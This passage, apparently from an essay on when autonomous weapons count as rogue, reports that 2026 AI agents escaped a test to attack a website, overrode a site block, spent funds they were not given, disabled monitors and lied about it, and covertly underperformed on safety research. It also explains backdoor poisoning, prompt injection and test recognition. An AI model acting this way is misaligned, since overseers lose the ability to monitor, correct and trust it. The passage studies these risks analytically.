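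This is also specification gaming. If the agent's score measures only how well the network survives, any disguise that stops an attack raises the score, and the Red Cross emblem counts the same as any other disguise. The law protects the emblem so that people can trust it, and each misuse gives attackers a reason to doubt the next genuine Red Cross site.

Kwik and Wiese's agent is hypothetical. They consider it a logical result of how current AI learns, which seems right if the agent can create websites and learns from results. It would also need opponents who respect the emblem, because the trick would not work against an attacker who ignores the law. This problem is easier to prevent than the drone's, because the forbidden disguises are few and known in advance. Engineers can block them with a fixed rule outside the part of the software that learns.

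### Behaving well only while tested

More worryingly, a system may pass its tests because it recognises them. In deceptive alignment, a system behaves as its makers want during training and testing because this serves some other goal, then behaves differently in use. Suppose an army puts an AI agent in charge of a group of drones, and training has left the agent with the goal of destroying as many vehicles as possible. In trials it asks permission before every strike, because engineers retrain any version that doesn't. It recognises the test range from the coordinates, and stops asking when it is deployed over the front.

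The fault is again in the learned goal, but better test pictures would not expose it, because the system would pass those tests too. In Colijn and Podar's example, a surveillance system identifies enemy positions accurately in tests and then reports false ones in use, to avoid being shut down for poor performance. In both examples, the system must be able to tell a test from real use, plan ahead and understand that its present behaviour affects what people will do to it later.

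Evidence for such behaviour comes from language models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes controlled tests, run with the evaluation company Apollo Research, that measured covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Training the models to reason about written rules against such behaviour cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. It had no evidence at the time that models already in use could "flip a switch" and start scheming in seriously harmful ways.

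Test recognition has since become a bigger problem. In its written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, mentioned much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol that it might be under evaluation. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that this made its own tests of the model much less informative. A model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so this does not prove deception, but it weakens the main evidence for the model's good behaviour.

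A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. After a series of security incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. A military equivalent would be an agent that treats a live battlefield as an exercise.

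### What AI agents did in 2026

Most of the evidence that trained systems depart from their makers' intentions comes from general AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find the test's answers. The incident resembled Hamilton's hypothetical story, with a test score as the goal instead of radar sites.

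By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents of misbehaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June and that the company discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after the site had blocked its request. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical, but it went ahead. In another, a model paid for something from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

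The hospital case also shows how scoring can reinforce such behaviour. Another AI model graded the agent's work, marking some answers correct and others incorrect without consistently flagging the break-in. Bengio argues that successful cheating probably earned rewards in OpenAI's earlier training. If the scoring program does not detect cheating, training rewards the agent and makes it more likely to cheat the same way again. OpenAI has since improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

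Two agents weakened the system that OpenAI uses to watch for misbehaviour. On 3 October, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had applied an earlier instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, to the alerts as well, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. In a case from 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor while copying a piece of code, then told the user that it hadn't.

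This case clearly resembles that of the radio mast, but no one has shown that these agents gained anything by escaping the monitors. OpenAI said that both agents had considered keeping the safeguards and had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that the company thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents tried too hard to finish the task, but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. OpenAI is now testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for excuses to do so. An army that found its drone's recorder switched off would face the same uncertainty and would have to treat the drone as unsafe before it knew the reason.

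### Doing less than one can

OpenAI's study of a different problem had a better design. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra kept inventing obstacles and dropping working solutions when they used it for safety research. To check, they built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the code in each pair was technically the same, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one task look like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. The researchers used a hidden checklist to measure how much the model completed.

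Astra completed about 10 per cent of the checklist when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. Astra's gap was still 5 percentage points after the researchers excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after they also excluded runs in which the written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. Astra's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

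People disagree about how sinister this is. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, wrote that "we don't have evidence that the underperformance was strategic", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Williams thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds these tasks dubious but avoids refusing openly. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that account. The AI researcher Neel Nanda replied that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. The model seems to have underperformed out of excessive caution, but hiding this is a serious fault whatever the motive.

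The gap probably has mixed causes. It grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards results. One grader used in that stage gave a better score to secretly doing less than to refusing or doing the whole job, although OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the problem. A grader that rewards concealment is a fault in the goal as written, while caution that spreads from dangerous requests to safety research is a fault in the goal as learned. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs*, a 2026 overview, warns that one case can belong to several such categories.

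In the refusing version, the drone at least breaks off visibly. A drone that behaved like Astra would keep circling and report that it had found no armoured vehicles. Its commander would conclude that the area was empty and might send troops into it.

### How often agents cheat

OpenAI's reports, like the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, cannot show how common the problem is. The company acknowledges this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluator METR, collects cases from several companies but cannot rule out much more severe ones that nobody reported.

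In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, published results on how often AI agents cheated across 25 test scenarios. Cheating meant exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of cases. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates as 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

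Small rates add up, as they did over the 500 drone launches. An agent with a 4.1 per cent rate that meets 20 independent opportunities to cheat has about a 57 per cent chance of cheating at least once, and even at 0.8 per cent the chance is about 15 per cent. Gray Swan therefore recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero. Quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, it also says that models often learn to cheat in training, because a model rewarded for passing a check "can learn to pass it without doing the ...".

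The nearly eightyfold difference between the best and worst models suggests that training does not have to produce cheating and that developers' choices matter a great deal. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were among the worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. This is awkward for armies, because a weapon that must work without a connection to a company's servers has to run a model on its own hardware, and open-weight models are the easiest to get.

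### How far this applies to a drone's software

The drone that hit the ambulance has much simpler software than these agents. It takes in a picture and produces probabilities. It makes no plans, has no model of its testers, and cannot attack a radio mast unless "radio mast" is one of its labels and somebody has put it on the target list. Deceptive alignment therefore does not apply to it. Specification gaming could apply if engineers used a score to train the drone's choice of route or moment of attack. Goal misgeneralisation applies directly, because it needs only a clue that appears alongside the right answer in the training pictures. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that older weapons such as the Harpy avoid this problem because their simple tracking functions behave predictably.

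The evidence on agents bears more directly on the software around the drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a language model that the American company Scale AI has demonstrated for command, targeting and writing reports. Such a planning system could game its score, or quietly do less than it could, much as a coding agent could. The drone would receive the system's mistakes in an ordinary target list and act on them without any fault of its own.

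Sceptics can fairly say that "goal" and "misgeneralisation" are grand words for an old problem. The convoy drone's training data contains a misleading correlation, statisticians have warned about such correlations for generations, and the remedy is a better collection of pictures. Sceptics can explain the failure without attributing goals to the drone. They can add that companies do catch bad behaviour before release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more capable at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports.

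The sceptics are right that the drone has no motives, but there is reason to doubt their confidence in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had to pause internal use of a model in July because of failures that its pre-release tests had not captured. A defence ministry that buys one kind of drone is unlikely to test it more thoroughly than OpenAI tests its main products.

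However, it could borrow the method of OpenAI's paired tasks. Testers would take 1,000 pictures of ambulances driving alone and make a second version of each, identical except that the ambulance is in the middle of a convoy. The known-error drone would attack about five ambulances in each set. The learned-shortcut drone would attack none in the first set and all in the second, revealing the convoy rule. But this works only for features that testers think to vary. If they changed the season, paint colour and camera angle, but never the number of vehicles, they would approve the drone that hit the ambulance.

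## Departures caused by an adversary

Testers may approve a faulty drone because somebody has hidden the fault, and an enemy can interfere with a sound drone after testing. An enemy causes the strike on the ambulance in the deceived, planted-fault and taken-over versions of the mission. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell these versions from one another or from the ones in which no enemy took part.

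The enemy changes something different in each case. The deceived drone still has the goal its army gave it and takes orders from its own unit, but its picture of the world is false. The planted-fault drone detects the road, the ambulance and the painted sign accurately, and its unit can recall it, but its goal is no longer the one the ministry paid for. The taken-over drone may have an accurate picture and an unaltered goal, but these don't protect the ambulance because the enemy now gives the orders.

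### False pictures of the world

An enemy can jam a drone by drowning out the satellite signals it uses to work out its position, or spoof it by replacing those signals with false ones, so that it computes the wrong position. WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026) draws the same distinction. An enemy can also use a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, which leaves every signal genuine but puts a false object in front of the camera. If an ambulance is next to the decoy, the drone can kill the crew even when it hits exactly what it aimed at.

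In the deceived version, the enemy must falsify both the ambulance's appearance and the position. If the ambulance only looked like an armoured vehicle, the drone would ignore it because it is outside the marked area. If only the position were false, the drone would fly over the ambulance and identify it correctly. Jamming can also block the radio link, and then the unit can no longer recall the drone. No one else takes command of the drone, which continues with its last orders and whatever information it has about its surroundings.

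The closest human comparison is a loyal soldier who is deceived by an enemy in a stolen uniform. The enemy sends the soldier down the wrong road and warns that the next vehicle will be a tank. The soldier has made a mistake, and people would ask whether a careful soldier would have noticed something odd, such as the man's accent or a missing signpost. A drone can detect only the oddities its engineers have designed it to detect. They could make it compare its satellite position with a position calculated from its camera and a stored map, and break off if the two differ by more than 200 metres. Asking whether the drone should have detected the deception therefore means asking whether its designers, and the ministry that wrote the specification, should have made it able to do so.

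The check also has a drawback that a soldier's suspicion has to a lesser degree. An enemy who knows about the check can protect real armoured vehicles by triggering it on purpose, and the drones will go home every time. Drones that share software will nearly all make the same mistake, whereas some soldiers in a group will doubt a false order.

### The captured RQ-170

The most famous case of alleged spoofing dates from December 2011, when Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone that the CIA had been flying. Iranian state television showed the aircraft nearly intact. President Obama acknowledged that it was American and asked for it back, so nobody disputes that Iran had it, but how Iran got it is much less certain.

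The detailed account of the US drone's capture comes from one unnamed engineer, who was working on the aircraft according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said Iranian specialists cut the drone's communications, which left it flying on autopilot, and then fed it a false position. By this account, the drone landed itself in Iran while its data showed it at its home base in Afghanistan, and its underside was damaged because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

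Some evidence supports the story. A drone that fails at high altitude should break up when it hits the ground, and American officials who blamed a malfunction could not at first explain why this one hadn't. Western specialists told the newspaper that the method was plausible. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *Were US sailors 'spoofed' into Iranian waters?* argues that the claim became much more credible when Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas showed how such spoofing works. In 2013 they took over the navigation of a large yacht in the Mediterranean.

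The yacht demonstration shows that spoofing can work, but not that it worked on this aircraft. American specialists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* said Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. Aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 relied mainly on inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements, without satellites. The law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote that he doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). General Norton Schwartz, the head of the US Air Force, said that his service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, according to SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone*. The Air Force had looked into a combination of pilot error and technical malfunction, but it did not publish its findings.

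The anonymous claim conflicts with an official denial given without evidence, so spoofing remains possible, but outsiders have no good way to judge how likely it is. If the engineer told the truth, the drone was deceived rather than hijacked, because it ran its ordinary landing routine on false data and the Iranians did not have to break into its control signals. Deception can still give an adversary nearly as much control as hijacking, since someone who controls an aircraft's computed position can steer it a long way without sending it any commands.

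### Drones that strayed into NATO countries

Better evidence comes from northern Europe in 2026. Some of the long-range drones that Ukraine sent against Russia's Baltic ports came down in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Finnish police and border guards investigated four that fell in March and April, all carrying explosives. They concluded in September that Ukraine had not aimed at Finland and that strong jamming of satellite navigation, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, according to The Straits Times' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. A prosecutor found no grounds for criminal liability and closed the case.

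The Finns examined the wrecks, analysed monitoring data and exchanged information with other countries, including Ukraine, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*. All four drones were of the same type. A faulty part might explain one stray drone, but four of the same type are hard to explain without the jamming recorded in that area at the time.

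The evidence from Estonia is less complete. On 25 March a drone struck the chimney of the Auvere power station, less than 50 kilometres from a Russian port that Ukraine was attacking that night. According to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026), some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and flights of this length magnify small navigational errors. In May a Romanian fighter jet shot down another drone over Estonia. Russia was spoofing and jamming heavily at the time, according to Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). The spoofing and jamming gave Russia the opportunity to divert the drone, but they don't by themselves establish that it did.

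By December, 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Martin Herem, named Russian interference and human or technical errors in setting the routes as possible causes. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that arrived on 11 November by way of Lithuania and Latvia. Herem saw no reason to doubt that the incursions were unintended, because Ukraine had launched thousands of drones at targets nearby. That is a good argument against a Ukrainian plan to use Estonian airspace, but it does not help to choose between a wrong route and a jammed receiver, since either would affect a small share of flights.

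Ukrainian officials go further and say that Russia redirects the drones deliberately. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, thinks it is probably an exaggeration to say that Russia systematically "takes over" Ukrainian drones and sends them into NATO countries, and that in most cases electronic disruption caused navigation errors. The difference affects how the drone is classified. It was serving Russia's purpose when it hit the chimney if Russia chose the destination, but if Russia was only shielding its ports, neither side wanted the drone to go there.

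### Planted goals

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to make the trained system behave as the tamperer wants. It can create a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the planted-fault version, the trigger is the painted sign. This drone's test results would look normal because no ambulance in the test pictures carries the sign.

Tampering can happen anywhere in the supply chain, the series of companies that provide a weapon's parts, data and software. It does not always affect the weapon's goal. A tampered camera would falsify the drone's picture, and a tampered radio could let the enemy give it orders. A limit that a supplier states openly, as Anthropic did, differs from tampering because the buyer knows about it.

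Until recently, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. Large models therefore seemed safer than small ones, because they train on far more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to try to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

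With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the backdoor worked in models of every size, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data, which contained more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model's. The backdoor may still have worked because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

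Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through later training. They built AI agents with up to 4 billion parameters and poisoned only the first stage of training. They tested two triggers meant to make the agent run a command of an outsider's choosing on the user's computer, and counted a test request as a success for the tamperer if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. When 0.1 per cent of the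 text was poisoned, the largest agent ran the command for 92.7 per cent of the requests containing the more effective trigger and 10.5 per cent of those containing the other.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and the clean one 58.3. Without the trigger, the agents ran the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. The stronger trigger also worked as well on variants that had not appeared in the poisoned text, so a planted rule can cover more cases than its author's examples.

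These results do not mean that 250 documents could turn an agent against its user, because the rate of 0.1 per cent amounted to some 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the weaker trigger worked on only 1.4 per cent of requests, a figure from a single training run. The agents were also far smaller than commercial ones, though the backdoor worked better in the larger models tested.

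Two other studies found that planted behaviour can fade. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during one stage of later training stopped working after a clean round of preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned public comments nudged models towards an answer the attacker wanted. After clean training in following instructions, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend. The studies planted different behaviours at different stages, which may explain the disagreement. A ministry should not count on further clean training to remove a fault whose nature it doesn't know.

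All of these experiments used language models, whereas the drone's software sorts pictures. Its training collection is also far smaller, which makes planted items easier to find. If a tamperer put 250 pictures into a collection of 10,000, an inspector who opened 100 at random would have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a text collection of 260 million documents, the chance would be about 1 per cent even if the inspector opened 10,000. The inspector must also recognise the picture as planted. A lorry labelled "armoured vehicle" would stand out, but a correctly labelled tank with a sign painted on it looks like any other tank. The drone's maker may also have started from a network that somebody else trained on millions of public pictures that nobody at the ministry has inspected.

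An indoctrinated soldier resembles this drone in that both receive accurate information and act on a goal that an enemy gave them. But the soldier had earlier loyalties, and friends may talk him out of his new ones. His new convictions also tend to show in what he says and does, whereas the planted rule leaves the drone's other behaviour unchanged. The drone had no earlier, uncorrupted version, because its network was trained on the tampered pictures from the start. Corrupting one collection of pictures also affects every drone in the series, while an indoctrinator has to work on each soldier.

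Deceiving a weapon can also plant a fault in it if the weapon keeps learning in use, because the enemy can distort what it learns from, as Areej warns in Homeland Security Newswire. Suppose the enemy drives decoys marked with a certain sign past the drones for a month, and the drones learn that the sign means armour. They will still attack vehicles with the sign after the decoys are gone, and the enemy will have planted this fault without entering a factory. If a system does not learn in use, the deception stops affecting it when the false signals stop.

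### A new commander

A drone that an enemy has taken over resembles a captured rifle, which fires for whoever holds it. Nobody blames the rifle or says that it disobeyed. Poland and Lithuania have warned of something very close to this. According to UNIAN's *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*, a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Times, they fear that Russia is collecting captured Ukrainian drones to attack a NATO country and make Ukraine look guilty.

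The comparison with a rifle breaks down when the weapon selects its own targets. An enemy who breaks into the radio link could, without steering the drone by hand, move the marked area to the road outside a hospital and leave the recognition software running. The drone would then look for armoured vehicles there with the same error rate as before, and sooner or later it would hit an ambulance. The enemy would have chosen the place but not the target, whereas a person firing a rifle chooses both. An army also finds out quickly that a rifle is missing, but it may not notice that a drone was hijacked if the drone flies home afterwards.

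Removing a weapon's radio link prevents an enemy from taking control of it by radio, but it also prevents the weapon's own operators from commanding it. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna, and if so, nobody could have seized it by radio in flight or called it back. Removing the link does not protect a weapon against false signals or a planted fault.

An enemy can take over an AI agent without access to a control link by injecting instructions into the text the agent reads, because a language model cannot reliably distinguish text it should only read from text it should obey. Suppose an army uses an agent to draw up target lists from intelligence reports, and the enemy plants a sentence in one of those reports instructing the agent to add an ambulance garage. If the agent complies, the drone receives an ordinary-looking list and carries it out as ordered, so the enemy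 has taken over the agent but not the drone.

There is little difference between deceiving such an agent and commanding it. The sentence "the garage houses tanks" is a lie, and "add the garage to the list" is an order. A human clerk would check the claim and ask who had sent the order. The agent processes both as text, and either may lead it to add the garage to the list.

Tiffany and colleagues propose a defence that does not depend on why an agent departs from its intended behaviour. Before the agent reads any outside material, a second model turns the user's request into a fixed set of rules on which actions the agent may take, and a separate program blocks everything else. The researchers found that, even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, the rules would still prevent 93 to 95 per cent of attacks on one set of tests and 62 to 85 per cent on another with longer tasks.

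A drone could have something similar, such as a device that locks the warhead outside the marked area whatever the software decides. This would stop many hijackings. But if false signals deceived the drone about its position, a lock that relied on those signals would fail too. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the model that writes the rules away from any data an attacker could have touched. The lock would likewise need its own source of position data.

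### Serving the enemy and serving nobody

Arguably, none of these drones is rogue. Unlike a rogue soldier, a compromised weapon serves the enemy, so the right word is "captured", "sabotaged" or "duped". The choice of word affects what the army does next. If it thinks the drone has gone rogue, it will retrain the software, but if it thinks somebody sabotaged the drone, it will look for the saboteur and ground the other drones from the same supplier.

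The stray drones in Finland are a problem for this argument because they may have served nobody. Ukraine did not want them there, and Russia may only have wanted them away from its ports. If a weapon counts as rogue whenever nobody intended what it did, a drone that jamming and wind carried into a Finnish forest is rogue, which is absurd. The requirement that the source of the departure lie in the system excludes these drones, because outside interference took them off their routes. The argument should therefore rest on where the cause lies as well as on whom the weapon serves.

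A planted fault raises a harder objection, because it can outlast its author's control. Suppose the enemy plants the rule about the painted sign in 2026 for use in one campaign. The war ends and the saboteurs retire. In 2031 a farmers' cooperative starts painting a similar sign on its lorries, and a drone from the old stock destroys one. The saboteurs do not want this and may never hear of it. They could not have stopped it, because the rule is in the parameters of drones that belong to somebody else.

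The experiment by Hu and colleagues makes the first part of this story credible. Their more effective trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, so the agent could act without any further step by the person who poisoned the data. That person kept some influence, because the command fetched further instructions that could change later. Someone who wrote a rule about painted signs would have no such influence.

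The best reply to the objection is a comparison with landmines. A mine that kills a farmer ten years after a war serves nobody either, but people do not call it rogue. They call it a remnant of the war and blame whoever laid it. The drone in 2031 likewise does what its saboteurs arranged, though nobody wants it any more. The comparison is imperfect because people who clear a minefield know the mines are dangerous, whereas the army that owns the drone believed it was sound. Still, it suggests that the better rule is to judge the drone by what its saboteurs intended when they sabotaged it. Otherwise the drone would become rogue when the last saboteur died, even though none of its parameters had changed.

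### Telling a planted fault from a learned one

After a strike, investigators do not know which of the possible causes was responsible. They can rerun a stored copy of the software on the drone's camera images and compare the records of the drone, the unit and the maker. If those records have survived, different causes leave different traces in them.

| Cause | Rerunning the software | Other records |
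|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The mistake is rare in similar pictures | The error rate matches the documents |
| Learned shortcut | The mistake returns whenever a certain feature is present | The training pictures contain a misleading pattern |
| Planted fault | The mistake returns whenever a certain feature is present | Perhaps false labels, a batch of pictures nobody can account for, or an altered file |
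| Deceived | The mistake returns with the recorded signals and disappears with true ones | The satellite position conflicts with other sensors |
| Taken over | The software would not have chosen this target | The drone received commands that the unit never sent |

Reruns alone cannot distinguish a learned shortcut from a planted fault, because training produces both in the same way. In an invented case, an army's drones have hit civilian vehicles three times in two months. Before anyone examines the software, investigators put the chance of a planted fault at 2 per cent, of a learned fault at 20 per cent and of ordinary error at 78 per cent. They base these judgements on how often each kind of fault has been found before and how hard the enemy is known to be trying to plant faults.

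All three vehicles carried the same painted marking. When engineers rerun the three pictures, the software repeats its mistakes, and when they erase the marking, it labels the vehicles correctly. A planted fault would produce this result with a probability of, say, 0.9, because a saboteur needs a recognisable trigger. For a learned fault the probability is 0.1, because the software could have learned to respond to dust, shadows, convoys or many other features instead. For ordinary errors it is 0.02 rather than zero, because a vehicle that scored just above the threshold may drop below it after almost any change to the picture.

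To combine the two sets of figures, the investigators multiply each starting probability by the probability of the result, and divide by the total:

$$P(\text{planted}\mid\text{reruns}) = \frac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9 + 0.20\times 0.1 + 0.78\times 0.02} = \frac{0.018}{0.0536} \approx 0.34$$

| Cause | Before the reruns | Probability of the result | Product | After the reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
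| Planted fault | 2% | 0.9 | 0.0180 | 34% |
| Learned fault | 20% | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 37% |
| Ordinary error | 78% | 0.02 | 0.0156 | 29% |

The reruns have made sabotage about seventeen times as probable as before, but it is still less likely than an honest mistake in training. A spokesman could truthfully say that the new evidence points towards sabotage, and many listeners would wrongly conclude that sabotage is the likely cause. The probability of sabotage also depends heavily on the investigators' initial estimate. If they had started with 0.5 per cent for a planted fault and left the learned fault at 20 per cent, they would have ended at about 11 per cent for a planted fault. If they had started with 5 per cent, they would have ended at about 56 per cent.

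More reruns can show that the marking triggers the attacks, but not whether someone intended it to. Suppose the engineers run the kind of paired test that would reveal a convoy rule, this time adding the marking to 1,000 new pictures of civilian vehicles, and the software calls nearly all of them armoured. This result is very unlikely under ordinary error (say 0.01) and equally likely under a planted or a learned fault (say 0.95 for each). The probabilities become 47 per cent for a planted fault, 52 per cent for a learned one and less than 1 per cent for ordinary error.

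Stored versions of the software can help show when the fault was introduced. The maker should keep every version with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint of the software in the drones differs from that of the approved version, somebody changed the software after approval. If they match, the fault was already there when the ministry signed, and the engineers can test the older versions. If the fourth version reacts to the marking and the third does not, the cause is probably the pictures the maker added for the fourth. Retraining without them would show whether the fault disappears.

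The pictures may show whether the fault was planted. The following figures assume that half of all saboteurs would use false labels, and that an honest collection has only a 1 per cent chance of containing a batch of false labels on vehicles with this marking. If the investigators find such a batch, the probability of a planted fault rises from 47 to about 98 per cent. If they find none, it falls only to about 31 per cent, because a careful saboteur would have used genuine pictures with correct labels. After that, only evidence about people can help, such as who chose the pictures, who paid them and what they wrote to each other.

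Logs matter most when a drone has been deceived or taken over. A log of the drone's decisions is of little use for detecting spoofing, because it will show a correct attack inside the marked area. The raw readings are more useful. If the satellite position jumps by a kilometre while the motion sensors register steady flight, the signal was probably false. To detect a takeover, investigators need both the unit's log of commands sent and the drone's log of commands received. A command that appears only in the drone's log came from an outsider or from a colleague with access to another transmitter.

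Often the records are missing. An attack drone destroys much of the evidence when it explodes, and after the RQ-170 came down, one of the two governments arguing about it had the aircraft. In August 2026 Estonians found drone wreckage near the village of Aakre, and the authorities do not know when it arrived. Without records, people rely on circumstantial arguments. After Iran seized two US Navy boats in January 2016, anonymous officials blamed bad navigation, and an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2016) tested the theory of spoofing against means, motive and opportunity. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but anyone who used it to assign blame would conclude that Russia diverted every drone that strays near its border, including those whose operators typed in the wrong route.

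### Who gains from "we were hacked"

An army that has destroyed an ambulance has a strong incentive to blame sabotage rather than its own error rate. Under that explanation, the commander who launched the drone and the ministry that approved it are victims. The maker also benefits, but less, because it would have to explain how a saboteur got into its training data. In the invented case, all of them could cite the marking as evidence of sabotage and leave out the 37 per cent.

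Some governments gain by denying that they were hacked. When Iran captured one of the United States' most secret drones in 2011, blaming a malfunction suited the United States better than admitting that Iran could bring the aircraft down, while Iran preferred to boast that it had. An enemy may also claim to have planted a fault when it did not. An army that believes such a claim may ground all its drones in response to nothing more than a press release.

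The same interests shape the dispute over the stray drones. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) quotes Heorhii Tykhyi, a spokesman for Ukraine's foreign ministry, as saying that Russia redirects the drones "on purpose", which puts the whole blame on Russia. Russian officials presented the crashes as evidence that Ukraine or the NATO countries threaten the region's security. Estonia and Latvia, which support Ukraine, mostly blame Russia, but after a drone crashed near a Latvian oil depot in May, a political crisis ended with the prime minister's resignation. Martins Vargulis, a former official of the Latvian defence ministry, told The Times that establishing responsibility can take several days, and that Russia benefits from the uncertainty in the meantime.

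Enemy interference also becomes a weaker excuse with repetition. The first time an enemy spoofs a drone, its owner can fairly claim surprise, but by the summer of 2026 everyone who sent drones past the Gulf of Finland knew about the interference. Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* reports that Hanno Pevkur, Estonia's defence minister at the time, argued that Ukraine could alter the routes and fit devices that destroy a drone when it leaves its course. Enemy interference may then explain why a drone went astray without fully explaining why it could still do harm.

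Finland's finding is credible because its police had the wrecks and did not have to defend a decision to launch the drones. Finland is not neutral, since it belongs to NATO and supports Ukraine, but an army that investigates its own drone does not have even that independence from the launch decision. The army can partly make up for this by giving outsiders the stored pictures, the software's fingerprint and the training records. Until it does, they have little reason to accept "we were hacked" over the likelier explanation that nobody tested for the marking.

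## Which state answers for the strike

A government that blames a rogue machine or an enemy hacker for a destroyed ambulance is usually arguing that the strike was not its own act. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for judging that argument in its articles on state responsibility. States and courts widely treat the articles as binding custom, though they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution means that the conduct legally counts as the state's act, and whether the act was lawful is a separate question. A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it and make good the harm, often with money. Because these rules do not send anyone to prison, they can pay less attention to what anyone was thinking.

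### Why disobedience does not free the state

Under article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, is the state's own conduct. Article 7 adds that this holds even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions". In 1929, a French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible for the killing of a Frenchman named Caire by two Mexican officers. After failing to extort money from him, they had taken him to the local barracks and shot him. The commission reasoned that the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that this status gave them, and that Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had countermanded the killing.

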